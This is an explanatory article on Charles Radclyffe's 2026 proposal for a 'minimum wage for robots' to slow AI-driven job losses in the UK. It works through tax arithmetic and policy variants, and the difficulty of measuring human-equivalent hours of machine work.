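# The "minimum wage for robots": Charles Radclyffe's proposal to tax AI and slow job losses

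## What Charles Radclyffe proposed in May 2026

The "minimum wage for robots" is a proposal to charge companies for using artificial intelligence (AI) in place of people. Charles Radclyffe, who runs a Cardiff company that automates office work, suggested it in a BBC interview in early May 2026. He wanted the charge to slow the spread of AI through workplaces, which would give the government time to act if the effect on jobs was bad. He described the proposal only in a few remarks in that interview and in part of a column the following month, so it lacks much of what a law would need.

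The proposal is a type of robot tax, a tax meant to make replacing workers with machines more expensive or to recover the revenue the state loses when they are replaced. "Robot" here covers any machine or software that does work an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, and most of what Radclyffe has in mind is software. Much of it consists of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. While a simple chatbot answers one question at a time, an agent given a supplier questionnaire might look up the company's policies, draft each answer, fill in the spreadsheet and email the result to a colleague for approval.

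### The BBC interview

Radclyffe thought policymakers were moving too slowly for a technology that companies were adopting fast, and that the government needed a "lever" to control the rollout. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that reported the interview, the lever would be a tax on robotic and digital AI employees, or a "minimum wage for robots". Companies using AI for tasks that people used to do would contribute more to the economy, and the extra cost would make them adopt it more slowly.

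In May 2026, Radclyffe proposed taxing AI more to slow its adoption than to raise revenue. Slower adoption would give the government time to react if the disruption to jobs became too great. He said companies using AI were not yet making widespread job cuts, though recruitment had noticeably fallen. He was worried about future job losses, especially among "white-collar workers in places like Cardiff", and warned that some people could be out of work "for the rest of their lives".

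A fall in recruitment is harder to see than a round of layoffs, since nobody loses a job they already hold, but it may still do lasting damage. NDTV set Radclyffe's warning beside one from Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that junior staff learn difficult office work by helping experienced people with the routine parts. If companies automate those parts too quickly, they lose what McAfee called the "apprenticeship ladder". Unlike Radclyffe's warning, McAfee's concerns the supply of skilled people in ten or twenty years, but both involve companies deciding not to fill junior posts.

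Radclyffe also cited his own business as evidence, in a part of the interview that technology journalist Nicole Kobie quoted in TechFinitive's *Yes, let’s tax the AI bots, but that isn’t enough*. He said that AI will be able to do data entry in 20 seconds that would take a person two weeks, and that every monthly bill his company sends to a client represents one job lost to the economy, "moved into a data centre". He said a charge on such work would "throttle the adoption of AI and create a more level playing field". He was presumably comparing workers, whose wages are taxed, with software that earns no wage, a comparison he made explicitly in June.

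Sellers rarely describe their own invoices this way, and the admission has some credibility because it does not obviously benefit his company. Whether a month's bill equals a job depends on what the company sells and what its clients do with the time they save.

### His career and his company

Radclyffe studied law at Cambridge and then went into business. According to his London Tech Week speaker biography, he has had three successful exits (sales of businesses in which he held a stake) and held senior roles helping the Royal Bank of Canada and Deutsche Bank adopt new technology. In 2010 he launched the American operations of BIPB, a data analytics firm now part of Keyrus, and later became its chief executive. His concern about digital ethics dates from those years. He then headed AI at Fidelity before co-founding EthicsGrade.

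EthicsGrade, a ratings agency headquartered in Amsterdam, graded companies on how well they governed AI and other digital technology. This was part of what investors call ESG, the environmental, social and governance risks that do not show up on a balance sheet. Radclyffe told Patrick Grady, in *5 Q’s with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, that he had seen at Fidelity how badly investors wanted such data. He did not think that public scandals were deterring companies from using AI. He wanted his agency to measure how well a company understood its stakeholders and delivered what they cared about, not to judge what was right. A compulsory charge to slow adoption is a much blunter tool than his remedy for the harms of AI at the time, which was to give investors information they could act on or ignore.

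His current company, EA Global AI, sells software that fills in long business documents. These include sustainability disclosures, due diligence questionnaires, tenders and responses to requests for proposals, in which a buyer invites suppliers to bid for a contract. The software works in Word, Excel and PDF files, drafts answers in language the client has approved, and links each answer to its supporting evidence. TechRound's *EA Global AI Limited*, a profile written largely in the company's own voice, says users complete sustainability submissions up to 90 percent faster and spend 66 percent less time responding to requests for proposals.

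The same profile presents the product as a help to staff. The company aimed to build AI that "enhances human expertise rather than attempting to replace it", with people checking and approving every draft. This fits poorly with the remark to the BBC about a job lost with every bill, and with the end of the profile, which praises the software for changing how companies handle forms that had "required costly human effort".

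Both descriptions can be right, for different clients. If the 66 percent figure is accurate, an employee who spends one eight-hour day a week on proposals saves a little over five hours and keeps the job. A team of three who work only on proposals would have about one person's work left. The employer might dismiss two people, bid for three times as many contracts, or not replace people who leave. The last option would fit Radclyffe's observation that hiring had dropped while layoffs had not. His remark is best read as a claim that clients need fewer hours of paid work. Whether that leads to lost jobs depends on decisions that he does not see and that his clients may not have made yet.

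### The June column

In *The UK Needs an AI Strategy Grounded in Reality*, a guest column that Business News Wales ran on 25 June, Radclyffe (2026) criticised a speech that Keir Starmer, the outgoing Prime Minister, gave at London Tech Week. Starmer had cited a former Unilever soap factory in Warrington, which developers plan to turn into a data centre, as a place where AI would bring investment and skilled jobs. The factory employed between 3,000 and 5,000 people at its peak and about 120 when it closed in 2020. Radclyffe expected the data centre to employ fewer people than the factory did at its peak, and probably fewer than it did just before closing, because data centres need little more than security guards and people to keep the power on. He gave no staffing figure for the new site.

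Radclyffe wrote that the industrial revolution looks splendid in hindsight, but that people who lived through it lost trades and livelihoods. He thought south Wales and the north of England might experience something similar. He expected outlying cities to lose white-collar jobs from their administrative centres, and London and the south-east to be less affected. This expands on his Cardiff remark from May, but it is still a forecast, without data on which towns depend on which kinds of office work.

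In the column, Radclyffe also defines the "minimum wage" more precisely than in the interview. He wrote that having once been unemployed made him want to price his product differently from other AI companies. He would charge the minimum wage for each human-equivalent hour, meaning each hour that the AI estimates a person would have needed for the work. Suppose that the data-entry job from the BBC interview would take a person two 40-hour weeks. At the current adult minimum of £12.71 an hour, the client would owe about £1,017. If the client paid that rate only for the 20 seconds that the machine runs, the bill would be about seven pence.

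A full-time month of about 173 hours comes to roughly £2,200 on this basis. If one of his monthly invoices is that large, his remark about a lost job at least fits the arithmetic. A smaller invoice would represent part of a job.

EA Global AI chose this pricing, though, and no law requires it. The company keeps the money, as any seller would under a price floor (a legal minimum price), whereas a tax would go to the state. One company cannot slow the adoption of AI by charging more than it needs to, because a client who finds the rate too high can buy from a competitor that charges by the month or by the token (a small unit of text that AI models read and write). To have the effect that Radclyffe described to the BBC, the charge would have to be compulsory for every supplier.

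Separately, Radclyffe argued that AI companies, however they price their products, are "taking money from government funds", because nobody pays the income tax and National Insurance (the UK payroll tax paid by both employers and employees) that would have been due on a person's wages for the same job. The state loses that revenue if the person who did the job ends up without work, but it collects much the same tax if they move to another job at similar pay. The argument therefore depends on his other fear, that many people who lose office jobs will not find new ones.

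In the May interview, Radclyffe wanted companies that use AI to contribute more, but in his June column he wanted to tax the companies that sell it. The reason he gave in June was lost revenue, and he did not mention slowing job losses. Raising revenue and slowing job losses conflict to some extent, since a charge that kept companies from using AI would raise little money.

### What the state collects on an hour of work

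The National Living Wage, the legal minimum for workers aged 21 and over, has been £12.71 an hour since 1 April 2026, according to the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. The minimum is £10.85 for workers aged 18 to 20, and £8 for workers under 18 and for apprentices who are under 19 or in their first year.

People pay income tax on earnings above the Personal Allowance of £12,570 a year. The government's *Income Tax rates and Personal Allowances* lists the rates as 20 percent up to £50,270, 40 percent from there to £125,140 and 45 percent above that. Wales has the same rates as England this year, and Scotland has its own. Employees also pay National Insurance, at 8 percent of earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2 percent above that. Their employer pays another 15 percent of their earnings above £5,000.

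The table applies these rates to two employees who each work 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year. One earns the National Living Wage. The other earns a salary of £35,000, chosen here only as an example of modest office pay.

| | National Living Wage | £35,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | £26,437 | £35,000 |
| Income tax | £2,773 | £4,486 |
| Employee's National Insurance | £1,109 | £1,794 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £3,216 | £4,500 |
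| Total to the state | £7,098 | £10,780 |
| Employer's cost per hour | £14.26 | £18.99 |

The state receives about 24 percent of what the employer spends on the first worker and 27 percent for the second. For the two-week data-entry job, the lost tax that Radclyffe wrote about in June would be around £273 at the National Living Wage and £415 at the higher salary. A charge that only replaced this revenue would be far smaller than one equal to the minimum wage, which came to £1,017 for the same job.

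The last row suggests that the charge would not fully level the playing field. A company that paid £12.71 for each human-equivalent hour would still spend less on the machine than on a minimum-wage worker, because it would also owe National Insurance for the worker. The machine would cost a third less than the £35,000 employee. Including pensions and office space would widen the gap, and including the time staff spend checking the machine's work would narrow it. But on these figures, a charge set at the minimum wage would do least for the white-collar workers whom Radclyffe named as most exposed, because most office salaries are above the minimum and companies would still have an incentive to replace those workers.

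The tax lost when software replaces a worker also depends on the employer's size. Eligible employers can take up to £10,500 a year off their National Insurance bill through the Employment Allowance, enough to cancel the employer's contribution for three full-time workers on the National Living Wage. If a small firm replaces one of its three workers with software, the state may therefore lose only that worker's income tax and employee contributions. Employers with a pay bill above £3 million also owe an Apprenticeship Levy of 0.5 percent.

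Some of these numbers will change in April 2027. The government has approved a 3.9 percent rise in all minimum wage rates and paused its move towards a single adult rate amid weaker hiring of young people, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026). The National Living Wage will rise by 50p to £13.21, worth £1,040 a year to someone working 40 hours a week, according to Cominetti (2026) in *It’s good to be flexible*, a commentary for the Resolution Foundation think tank. Income tax and employee's National Insurance will take about £291 of that £1,040, because the Personal Allowance is fixed at £12,570 and the higher-rate threshold at £50,270 until April 2028, as set out in an earlier policy paper, *The Personal Allowance and basic rate limit for income tax*. The government rejected broad-based tax rises in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on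 28 October.

The way the government sets the minimum wage creates a problem for tying a charge on machines to it. The Low Pay Commission, which recommends the rates, is now free to weigh higher pay against the risk to employment, and Cominetti judged that it had been conservative this year because of the state of the labour market. This is sensible for people's pay, but it could work backwards for software. If AI weakened hiring and the commission held the minimum wage down in response, the charge on machines would be held down too, just when Radclyffe would want it to rise.

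### First reactions and open questions

Oliver Conger, a manufacturer, thought it too early for policy. Kobie was more sympathetic in her article for TechFinitive, a publication for which Radclyffe has also written. She accepted that some tax on machine labour could ease the move away from income tax, but doubted that it would work, because companies would use accounting to avoid it. If the government taxed layoffs, she argued, companies would attribute the redundancies to business reasons. If it taxed the work that bots complete, the bots would become "a lot less productive on paper", and if it taxed spending, companies would move that spending to another line of their accounts. She also said that work might move abroad, and that British customers might bear the cost while the large technology companies kept collecting their fees. She would add a tax on data centres, higher corporate taxes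 on AI companies and some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

Her doubts about evasion are reasonable partly because Radclyffe never said what he would tax. An inspector could not count "digital employees", since one program may do the work of half a person or of fifty. The human-equivalent hour in his column would be a better unit, but he suggested it only as a way to bill clients. The rate is just as uncertain. The phrase "minimum wage" suggests £12.71 an hour, but replacing the lost income tax and National Insurance he complained about would require about £3.40 an hour for a worker on that wage.

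He also left open who would pay. A charge on companies that use AI would cover a bank that builds its own agents, but a charge on companies that sell AI might not. He wanted AI companies to "give back to the public purse", but did not say whether the money should go to people who lose their jobs, to retraining or into general spending. The column ends with a plea to value carers, nurses and others whose work depends on human contact, but he did not suggest using the tax to fund their pay.

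It is unclear when the charge would begin. Radclyffe spoke of a lever that would let the government react if the disruption became too great. That could mean a charge that starts now, to gain time, or a power that ministers hold in reserve until unemployment or hiring crosses a threshold. He named no threshold, and the evidence he gave in May, falling recruitment without widespread layoffs, could support either reading.

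## A price floor, a tax or a reserve power

The phrase "minimum wage for robots" could describe at least four policies. The government could set a legal minimum price for AI work and let suppliers keep the money. It could tax each human-equivalent hour at the full minimum wage. It could instead set a lower rate that only replaces the income tax and National Insurance a worker's pay would have produced. It could also give ministers a power to charge for AI but leave that power unused until job losses mount.

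Huw Thomas, the BBC correspondent who interviewed Radclyffe, reported that Radclyffe wanted a tax on the rollout of AI, a "minimum wage" for robots, "or a lever that the government could pull". NDTV treated the tax and the lever as the same thing, but the "or" suggests they are alternatives. The sentence is Thomas's paraphrase, so we can't be sure from it what Radclyffe meant.

### The cost of one job under each policy

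The data-entry job from the interview, which takes a person two weeks, shows how much the policies differ. These figures assume a 37.5-hour week, which is common in British offices, so they are slightly lower than the earlier ones, which assumed 40 hours.

At £12.71 an hour, two weeks' work costs £953 in wages and a full year's costs £24,785. At the rates in *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*, a year's pay generates £2,443 in income tax, £977 in employee's National Insurance and £2,968 in employer's National Insurance. The total is £6,388, or about 26 percent of the wage. For the two-week job, that is £246, or £3.28 an hour. The employer pays £1,067 for the two weeks, including employer's National Insurance.

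The client's bill also depends on what the AI supplier would charge without any new law. Suppose it would charge £100 for the job. The table compares the client's bill under each policy with the cost of employing a person, either on the National Living Wage or on £35,000 a year. Employing the better-paid person for two weeks costs £1,519. The tax rows show the bill if the supplier adds the whole tax to its price.

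| | Supplier receives | State receives from the charge | Client pays | Saving against minimum-wage worker | Saving against £35,000 employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge, or an unused reserve power | £100 | £0 | £100 | £967 | £1,419 |
| Legal minimum price | £953 | £0 | £953 | £114 | £566 |
| Tax equal to the minimum wage | £100 | £953 | £1,053 | £14 | £466 |
| Tax replacing lost revenue | £100 | £246 | £346 | £722 | £1,174 |

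A tax equal to the minimum wage removes nearly all the saving on minimum-wage work. The software would then be cheaper than the worker only if the supplier charged less than £114, the employer's National Insurance on the wage, for two weeks' output. The tax that replaces lost revenue is about a quarter as large and would leave the client £722 of its £967 saving. At this supplier's price, few companies would delay buying the software because of the smaller tax, so it would raise money but do little to slow adoption.

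The result changes if the supplier is as expensive as EA Global AI. A £3.28 tax would raise its stated rate from £12.71 to £15.99, more than the £14.23 an hour that a minimum-wage worker costs the employer. The same small tax could price Radclyffe's company out of the lowest-paid work but hardly affect a rival that charges £100 for two weeks of the same work.

### A legal minimum price

A minimum wage is a price floor, so the most literal reading of "minimum wage for robots" is a legal minimum price. The best evidence for that reading is how Radclyffe prices his own product, though he did not ask Parliament to require anyone else to price that way.

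Wales has had a price floor for alcohol since 2020. Shops and pubs must charge at least a set amount for each unit, and the businesses that make and sell the drink keep the extra money. A floor for AI would work the same way. In the example, the client would pay the supplier £853 more for identical work.

This gives suppliers a strong reason to find more customers. A company that earns £953 for 20 seconds of computing can afford a large sales team. It can also compete by offering free software or consultancy with each order, which would amount to a discount that inspectors would struggle to find. Neither the client nor the supplier has a reason to report a sale below the floor, whereas an employee paid less than the minimum wage has a reason to complain. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on complaints from competitors.

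A floor could also send money abroad. If a British company keeps the £967 saving, some of it becomes profit that the UK can tax, and some may reach customers through lower prices. Under a floor, most of the saving goes to the supplier instead, increasing its profits. Sam Mitha, a former official at HM Revenue and Customs, wrote in Tax Journal in 2017 that he expected most of the profits from automation might go to a few Silicon Valley companies, which could arrange their affairs to pay little tax on them.

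Judging by the pricing Radclyffe has described, a floor at £12.71 would cost his company, EA Global AI, nothing and would force cheaper rivals to raise their prices to match. Nothing he has said shows that he wants a floor for that reason. The tax he did ask for would fall on his own company too. At £12.71 an hour, EA Global AI would have to double its price to £25.42 or hand over all its revenue.

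A floor would do little for most office workers, because few jobs pay as little as the minimum. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1.7 million jobs, or 5.9 percent of the total, pay the National Living Wage or within 5p of it. The government's main reference point for the rate is two-thirds of median hourly earnings, which implies a median of roughly £19 an hour. An employer who replaced a worker on median pay would save about a third of the wage even after paying the floor price. The law could set higher floors for better-paid work, such as £17.95 an hour for the £35,000 job, but it would need a separate rate for each kind of office work and a rule for deciding which kind a piece of software had done.

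Even for minimum-wage work, paid holiday adds to the cost gap that National Insurance creates between worker and machine. A full-time worker gets at least 5.6 weeks of it a year, so the employer pays for 1,950 hours and receives about 1,740 hours of work. Wages and National Insurance then come to £15.95 per hour worked, before any pension contribution, and a machine at the floor price is still 20 percent cheaper.

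### A tax at the minimum wage, or a quarter of it

Radclyffe's comments in May point more clearly to a tax than to a price floor, since Thomas and NDTV both reported that he wanted a tax. The company using the AI would pay it, at least at first, and the state would receive the money.

The smaller tax comes from his June complaint about lost revenue, which he aimed at companies that sell AI. Mitha worked out how a similar tax might apply to companies that use AI. The law would assign each robot a notional salary equal to the pay of the worker it replaced, and the company would pay income tax and National Insurance on it, much as Bill Gates had suggested earlier that year. The company could not deduct the notional salary from its taxable profits. The salary would rise each year with earnings or prices to preserve the tax's value.

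Mitha doubted this would work in practice, because companies cannot easily link a piece of technology to particular lost jobs. A new system may do a fifth of ten people's work, and the employer may then reorganise the whole department. The link is even harder to make if a company stops recruiting, which Radclyffe said he was seeing. The tax office then has no former employee's salary to use, and the company can say it never intended to fill the post.

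The amount of revenue the state loses is also unclear. Income tax and National Insurance understate the loss if the worker stays unemployed, because people without wages spend less and pay less VAT. Mitha put the income tax, National Insurance and VAT paid by a worker on average earnings at more than £11,000 a year in 2017, excluding the employer's contribution. Kobie, writing for TechFinitive, added the cost of retraining and unemployment support, and concluded that the tax would have to be very high to cover everything.

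However, a company that saves money by using AI may pay more corporation tax. If the client in the example kept its whole £967 saving as profit and paid the main rate of 25 percent, the state would collect £242, almost as much as the £246 it had lost. Mitha thought the extra corporation tax would often fall short, since companies can set past losses against their profits and deduct the licence fees they pay to AI developers. Competition may also force the client to pass the saving on to its customers. But a tax that charged the full £246 every time would sometimes collect more than the state had lost.

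### How far the comparison with a human minimum wage works

The minimum wage exists for people who live on their pay. Every year the Low Pay Commission, whose nine members represent employers, workers and independent experts, recommends a rate after considering the cost of living, the labour market and the effect on businesses. It estimates that the rise in April 2026 added £11.90 a week to the take-home pay of a single person working 35 hours. After inflation, the adult rate is worth over 75 percent more than in 2009.

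None of this applies to software, which has no living costs. In *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis* (2017), the economist and former Greek finance minister gave the example of Nexus, a robot that replaces a man named Ken as the operator of a harvester. Varoufakis argued that Nexus is no more autonomous than the harvester unless it becomes conscious, in which case it would deserve a living wage, benefits and the vote. Mitha argued that robots earn no income and have no legal identity, so a tax on robots is really a tax on the capital a company has invested in them.

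A minimum wage also helps workers who have little bargaining power. Someone who needs a job quickly, in a town with few employers, may accept less than the work is worth to the employer. A legal minimum can then raise pay without eliminating many jobs, because the employer was already making a profit on each worker. AI suppliers do not need this protection, because they set their own prices and can turn customers away. If they agreed among themselves to charge at least £12.71 for each human-equivalent hour, competition authorities would treat the agreement as a cartel.

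The comparison works better for undercutting. A minimum wage prevents a desperate applicant from offering to do a job for £8 an hour, so other applicants do not have to match that offer. A minimum price for AI would similarly limit how far software could undercut them, and this may be what Radclyffe meant by a "level playing field". But when a machine wins the job at the floor price, the money goes to a software company instead of a worker.

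In this respect a charge on AI is closer to a tariff, which protects domestic producers by making foreign goods more expensive. According to Mitha, the former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers made a similar comparison when he criticised a robot tax as "protectionism against progress".

A tax could come closer to the purpose of a minimum wage if the government used the revenue to pay people who had lost work. Radclyffe has not proposed this. A legal minimum price looks more like a minimum wage, but workers would get none of the money unless the higher price saved their jobs.

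A cautious commission might hold down the charge on AI along with the minimum wage, but linking the two rates would offset most of the extra incentive to automate the lowest-paid jobs when the wage rises. The 50p rise due in April 2027 will cost most employers about 57p an hour including National Insurance. If the charge also rose by 50p, the difference in cost between a worker and a machine would hardly change.

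### A power held in reserve

Radclyffe told Thomas it was "mystifying how we don't have a plan, ready to go" in case the worst predictions came true. This fits a reserve power better than a tax that starts immediately, as does Thomas's report that the tax would let the government intervene if the effect on jobs was particularly disruptive. The remark about throttling adoption fits an immediate tax better, because an unused power does not raise the price of AI.

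The reserve power could still have some effect on companies that plan ahead. If a company thought there was a 20 percent chance that ministers would impose the £953 charge, it should add about £191 to the expected cost of each two-week job. Companies would ignore the power, though, if they thought no minister would ever use it.

The main argument for passing such a law early is that new taxes take a long time to agree on. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, a tax scholar compared an AI tax with the slow international effort to reform taxes on multinational companies, and concluded that work on it should start now. He said it would be "fine" if so many people stayed in work that nobody needed the tax.

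Britain has given ministers reserve powers over tax before. The Finance Act 1961 allowed the Treasury to raise or lower customs duties, excise duties and purchase tax by up to 10 percent between Budgets, and Chancellor Selwyn Lloyd used this power that July. The Act also let the Treasury charge employers up to four shillings a week per employee if it needed to cool the economy, but no government ever did. This suggests that ministers are more willing to adjust an existing tax than to start a new one, although one case from the 1960s is weak evidence.

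#### Choosing an indicator

With an automatic trigger, the charge would begin when a published figure crossed a threshold. The energy profits levy, a windfall tax on North Sea oil and gas producers, has a similar trigger that ends the tax instead of starting it. Under rules the government announced in June 2023, the levy would end early if average oil and gas prices both stayed at or below set levels, originally $71.40 a barrel and 54p a therm, for two consecutive quarters. This trigger is fairly easy to operate because markets publish the prices every day and no single taxpayer controls them.

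No equally clear number exists for jobs lost to AI. The unemployment rate is familiar and hard to manipulate, but it rises for many reasons. In HM Treasury's October Budget, the government blamed the conflict in the Middle East for a weaker growth outlook. If expensive energy raised unemployment, a trigger based on the unemployment rate would impose a new charge on companies during a downturn that AI had not caused. Unemployment also tends to rise only after companies have spent months cutting recruitment.

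Vacancies would respond sooner. But according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026), vacancies in roles exposed to AI were already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They fell further just afterwards and have risen since the summer of 2024. A charge triggered by the fall in these vacancies might have started before most offices had any AI to tax and ended while companies were adopting it quickly. Comparing exposed roles with the rest of the labour market would help separate the effect of AI from a general slowdown, but somebody would have to decide which roles count as exposed and update the list as the technology improved.

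Another approach is to base each company's charge on its own decisions instead of a national threshold. Mitha pointed to American states that track redundancies to set how much an employer pays into unemployment insurance. This existing levy responds automatically to job losses, and a company that keeps its staff does not pay for one that dismisses them. But it would miss posts that employers never fill, because nobody loses a job or claims benefits.

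Mitha suggested adapting the American system into a levy on companies that lay off workers after introducing robots. The charge would depend on either the fall in the company's total wage bill or its spending on robots. If the law dropped the requirement for layoffs, the wage-bill version could also cover some of the jobs lost when companies don't replace people who leave. But a wage bill also falls when a company loses a large customer or sells a division. A new company that used AI from the start would owe nothing, because its wage bill would not have fallen, and it could take business from an older competitor that was paying the levy.

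The government is collecting more evidence, but it has not said what would make it act. The AI Economics Institute (2026), a joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote in its prospectus that how AI capabilities turn into economic effects is "not yet well understood". A government review published in January, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), had reached a similar conclusion about the most important policy questions. In June the law firm CMS (2026) reported that the government was asking businesses for aggregated information on how AI was changing roles, skills and employment. This information could help to show a national trend but not which companies owed a tax, and companies might answer less frankly if they thought their replies could lead to one.

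The Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked about AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. In an answer on 30 November, recorded in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the minister Andrew Western said the government was "actively monitoring" AI's effect on jobs. He mentioned an extra £23 million for the institute, free AI training for adults and help for young people entering work, but named no level of job losses at which the government would do more.

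#### Who decides, and how quickly

If no indicator is good enough to work automatically, someone has to make a judgement. The Low Pay Commission is one possible model. Employers and workers are both represented on it, and it has agreed its recommendations unanimously every year. It also has experience of working to a fixed rule. According to Cominetti, it followed government targets from 2015 until it recently regained its discretion.

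The commission's timetable is slow, however. The government issued its instructions for the 2027 rates on 16 March 2026, the commission makes its recommendations in October, and the new rates take effect the following April. A body on the same timetable would take over a year to turn a request for advice into a charge on AI.

Ministers can act faster when a tax already exists. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced that it would raise the surcharge on bank profits from 3 percent to 6 percent on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks later, and keep it there for 15 months. HM Revenue and Customs already knows which banks owe the surcharge and how to calculate their profits, whereas a charge on AI would begin without a list of taxpayers or an agreed way to measure the work AI does.

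Delay matters because a company that has closed a department and rebuilt its systems around software is unlikely to rehire the people it dismissed, although a new charge may discourage it from going further. Mitha expected a rush to automate and lay off workers while Parliament debated a robot tax. A published trigger could cause a similar rush whenever the indicator neared the threshold, and the resulting layoffs might push the indicator over it.

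The risk that companies rush to adopt AI before a tax starts depends on what the government taxes. If it taxes purchases or redundancies, a company can avoid the tax by making them early. If it taxes each human-equivalent hour, a company that adopts AI early still has to pay for every hour the software works after the tax starts, so it gains much less by rushing.

A reserve power that could take effect within weeks would therefore need most parts of a working tax already in place. Parliament could pass the tax with a rate of zero, define what it covers, and let ministers set a higher rate by order after a vote in the Commons. Mitha wanted ministers to have a similar power to widen the legal definition of a robot as technology changed, and wanted companies to report on their use of robots. The European Parliament rejected both a statutory definition and reporting requirements in February 2017,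 on the grounds that they could stifle innovation. Under a zero-rate tax, companies would have to report how much work their AI does before they owed anything, knowing that ministers might later tax that work.

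## How to count an hour of machine work

The software does the two-week data-entry job in 20 seconds, while a person would have needed 75 hours. At the minimum wage, the client would owe about 7p for the software's running time or £953 for the person's hours, which is 13,500 times as much. Only the larger charge could make a company reconsider buying the software.

A higher hourly rate for machines would not fix this. To collect £953 from 20 seconds of running time, the government would have to charge about £171,600 an hour. At that rate, the tax would also be £953 when a chatbot runs for 20 seconds on an email and saves somebody five minutes. Running time also falls whenever a supplier buys faster chips, so the charge would shrink as the software got better at replacing people.

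The human-equivalent hour, which Radclyffe uses to price his own product, avoids both problems because it measures the work rather than the machine. But somebody has to estimate how long a person would have taken, and even his own example is vague about this. Thomas reports in *AI firms should face 'minimum wage for robots' to limit job cuts* that these tasks had taken "up to" two weeks. If a typical one took two days, the charge would be £191.

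### Who writes down the hours

Under Radclyffe's pricing, the seller's AI estimates the hours. The client has a reason to challenge a high estimate, because more hours mean a bigger bill. But a tax on those hours gives both companies a reason to keep the estimate low.

If the supplier that charges £100 for the two-week job records 75 hours, the tax is £953. If it records 25 hours, the tax is £318, and the supplier and its customer can share the saving of about £635. The clerk who used to do the work has the best reason to object but never sees the invoice. VAT partly guards against this kind of collusion because a business customer can usually reclaim the VAT on its invoices and so wants the seller to record it. A tax on human-equivalent hours would have no such safeguard unless customers could reclaim it, which would defeat its purpose.

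A tax inspector would also struggle to check the estimate afterwards. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that AI makes it harder for clients to see what went into the work they buy, because a consultancy can produce the same report with very different amounts of staff time and computing. The client at least knows what it ordered, but an inspector who arrived a year later would have only the finished spreadsheet and a log recording 25 hours.

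The government could publish standard times instead of relying on the seller's estimate. Garages already do something similar when they bill from manuals that list the hours for each repair. Standard times might work for a common form that hardly changes between customers, but they would work less well for the questionnaires and tenders that EA Global AI completes, which can have twenty questions or four hundred. Officials could instead run their own estimating software and make suppliers submit each job to it, but clients would have to let the tax office see confidential documents. Either way, officials would need to know how long the work takes people.

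### How accurate the estimates are

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where companies often record how long tasks take. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions, then compared the estimates with the times developers had logged. The correlation was 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, which compares times by ratio, and 1 would be a perfect match. The developers' own estimates reached 0.67, although they knew the code and had seen similar tasks. Squaring these figures shows that the model's estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in logged times, and the developers' for under half. Showing the model ten worked examples raised its correlation only to 0.48.

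The model also tended to overestimate the time needed for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones. A tax based on such estimates would overcharge small jobs and undercharge big ones, so suppliers could cut their tax bills by combining small jobs into one large order.

In February, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported closer agreement. One of its researchers had GPT-5 read records of programming sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, with a correlation of 0.83, and were usually higher. But the comparison used only 34 human estimates, which were also guesses about work nobody had done without AI. A threefold error could turn the £953 charge into £318 or £2,859.

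Newer models may do better, and some errors would cancel out for a client that buys thousands of jobs. But nobody in these studies had a financial stake in the answer. Once a company does, its errors will probably stop being random.

Even with perfect timing, the charge would depend on whose time is used. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI on office tasks, uses a junior worker without AI as its standard. Twenty people did the tasks by hand, and the researchers averaged the two shortest valid times for each one. Suppose five clerks take 60, 70, 75, 90 and 110 hours to do the data-entry job. Averaging the two shortest times gives 65 hours and a charge of £826, while averaging all five gives 81 hours and a charge of £1,030.

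METR (2026) discussed a similar choice in a January note on the limits of its timings. It times skilled professionals and combines the results with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. An ordinary average would raise its figures by about 25 percent. Researchers can pick either method and stick to it, but a tax authority would have to defend its choice against companies that wanted the other one.

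Small changes in wording seem to matter less. *AgentTime* (2026) found that two AI models' estimates of how long a task would take moved by only about 3 percent when the prompt said "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional". Anthropic had found similar stability across different wordings. This would help a tax office get consistent answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

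Long jobs are the hardest to check because timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the data-entry job is 75 hours long.

### When nobody does the task by hand

All these estimates depend on people who still do the work, or did it recently. Varoufakis saw a similar problem in taxing the robot Nexus on the last salary of Ken, the harvester operator it replaced. Ken's pay would have changed if he had stayed, and Varoufakis expected the farmer and the tax office to fight over "impossible estimates" of how much. He added that some future machines will do jobs no human has done, so there will be no earlier salary to base the tax on.

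This objection applies only partly to Radclyffe's unit, because its rate is tied to the minimum wage, which changes every year. But the number of hours still goes out of date. A clerk who needed 75 hours in 2026 might need 40 in 2032 with better spreadsheets and cleaner data, even without AI. If every company has automated the job by then, nobody will know how many hours a clerk would need.

Programming may already be heading that way. On 24 February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to join its experiment comparing work with and without AI, because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, so the refusals do not prove that programmers can no longer work by hand. Even so, they show that a government wanting new timings would have to pay people to work in a way they had given up.

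Lawyers face the same question when they bill by the hour. Andrew Hogan, writing for the Law Society, thinks that once AI can produce a sound draft quickly, it is harder to claim that the work "really" took eight hours. He would charge for the value of the work instead. A tax on human-equivalent hours would require someone to keep counting the draft as eight hours of work after clients had stopped paying for eight hours.

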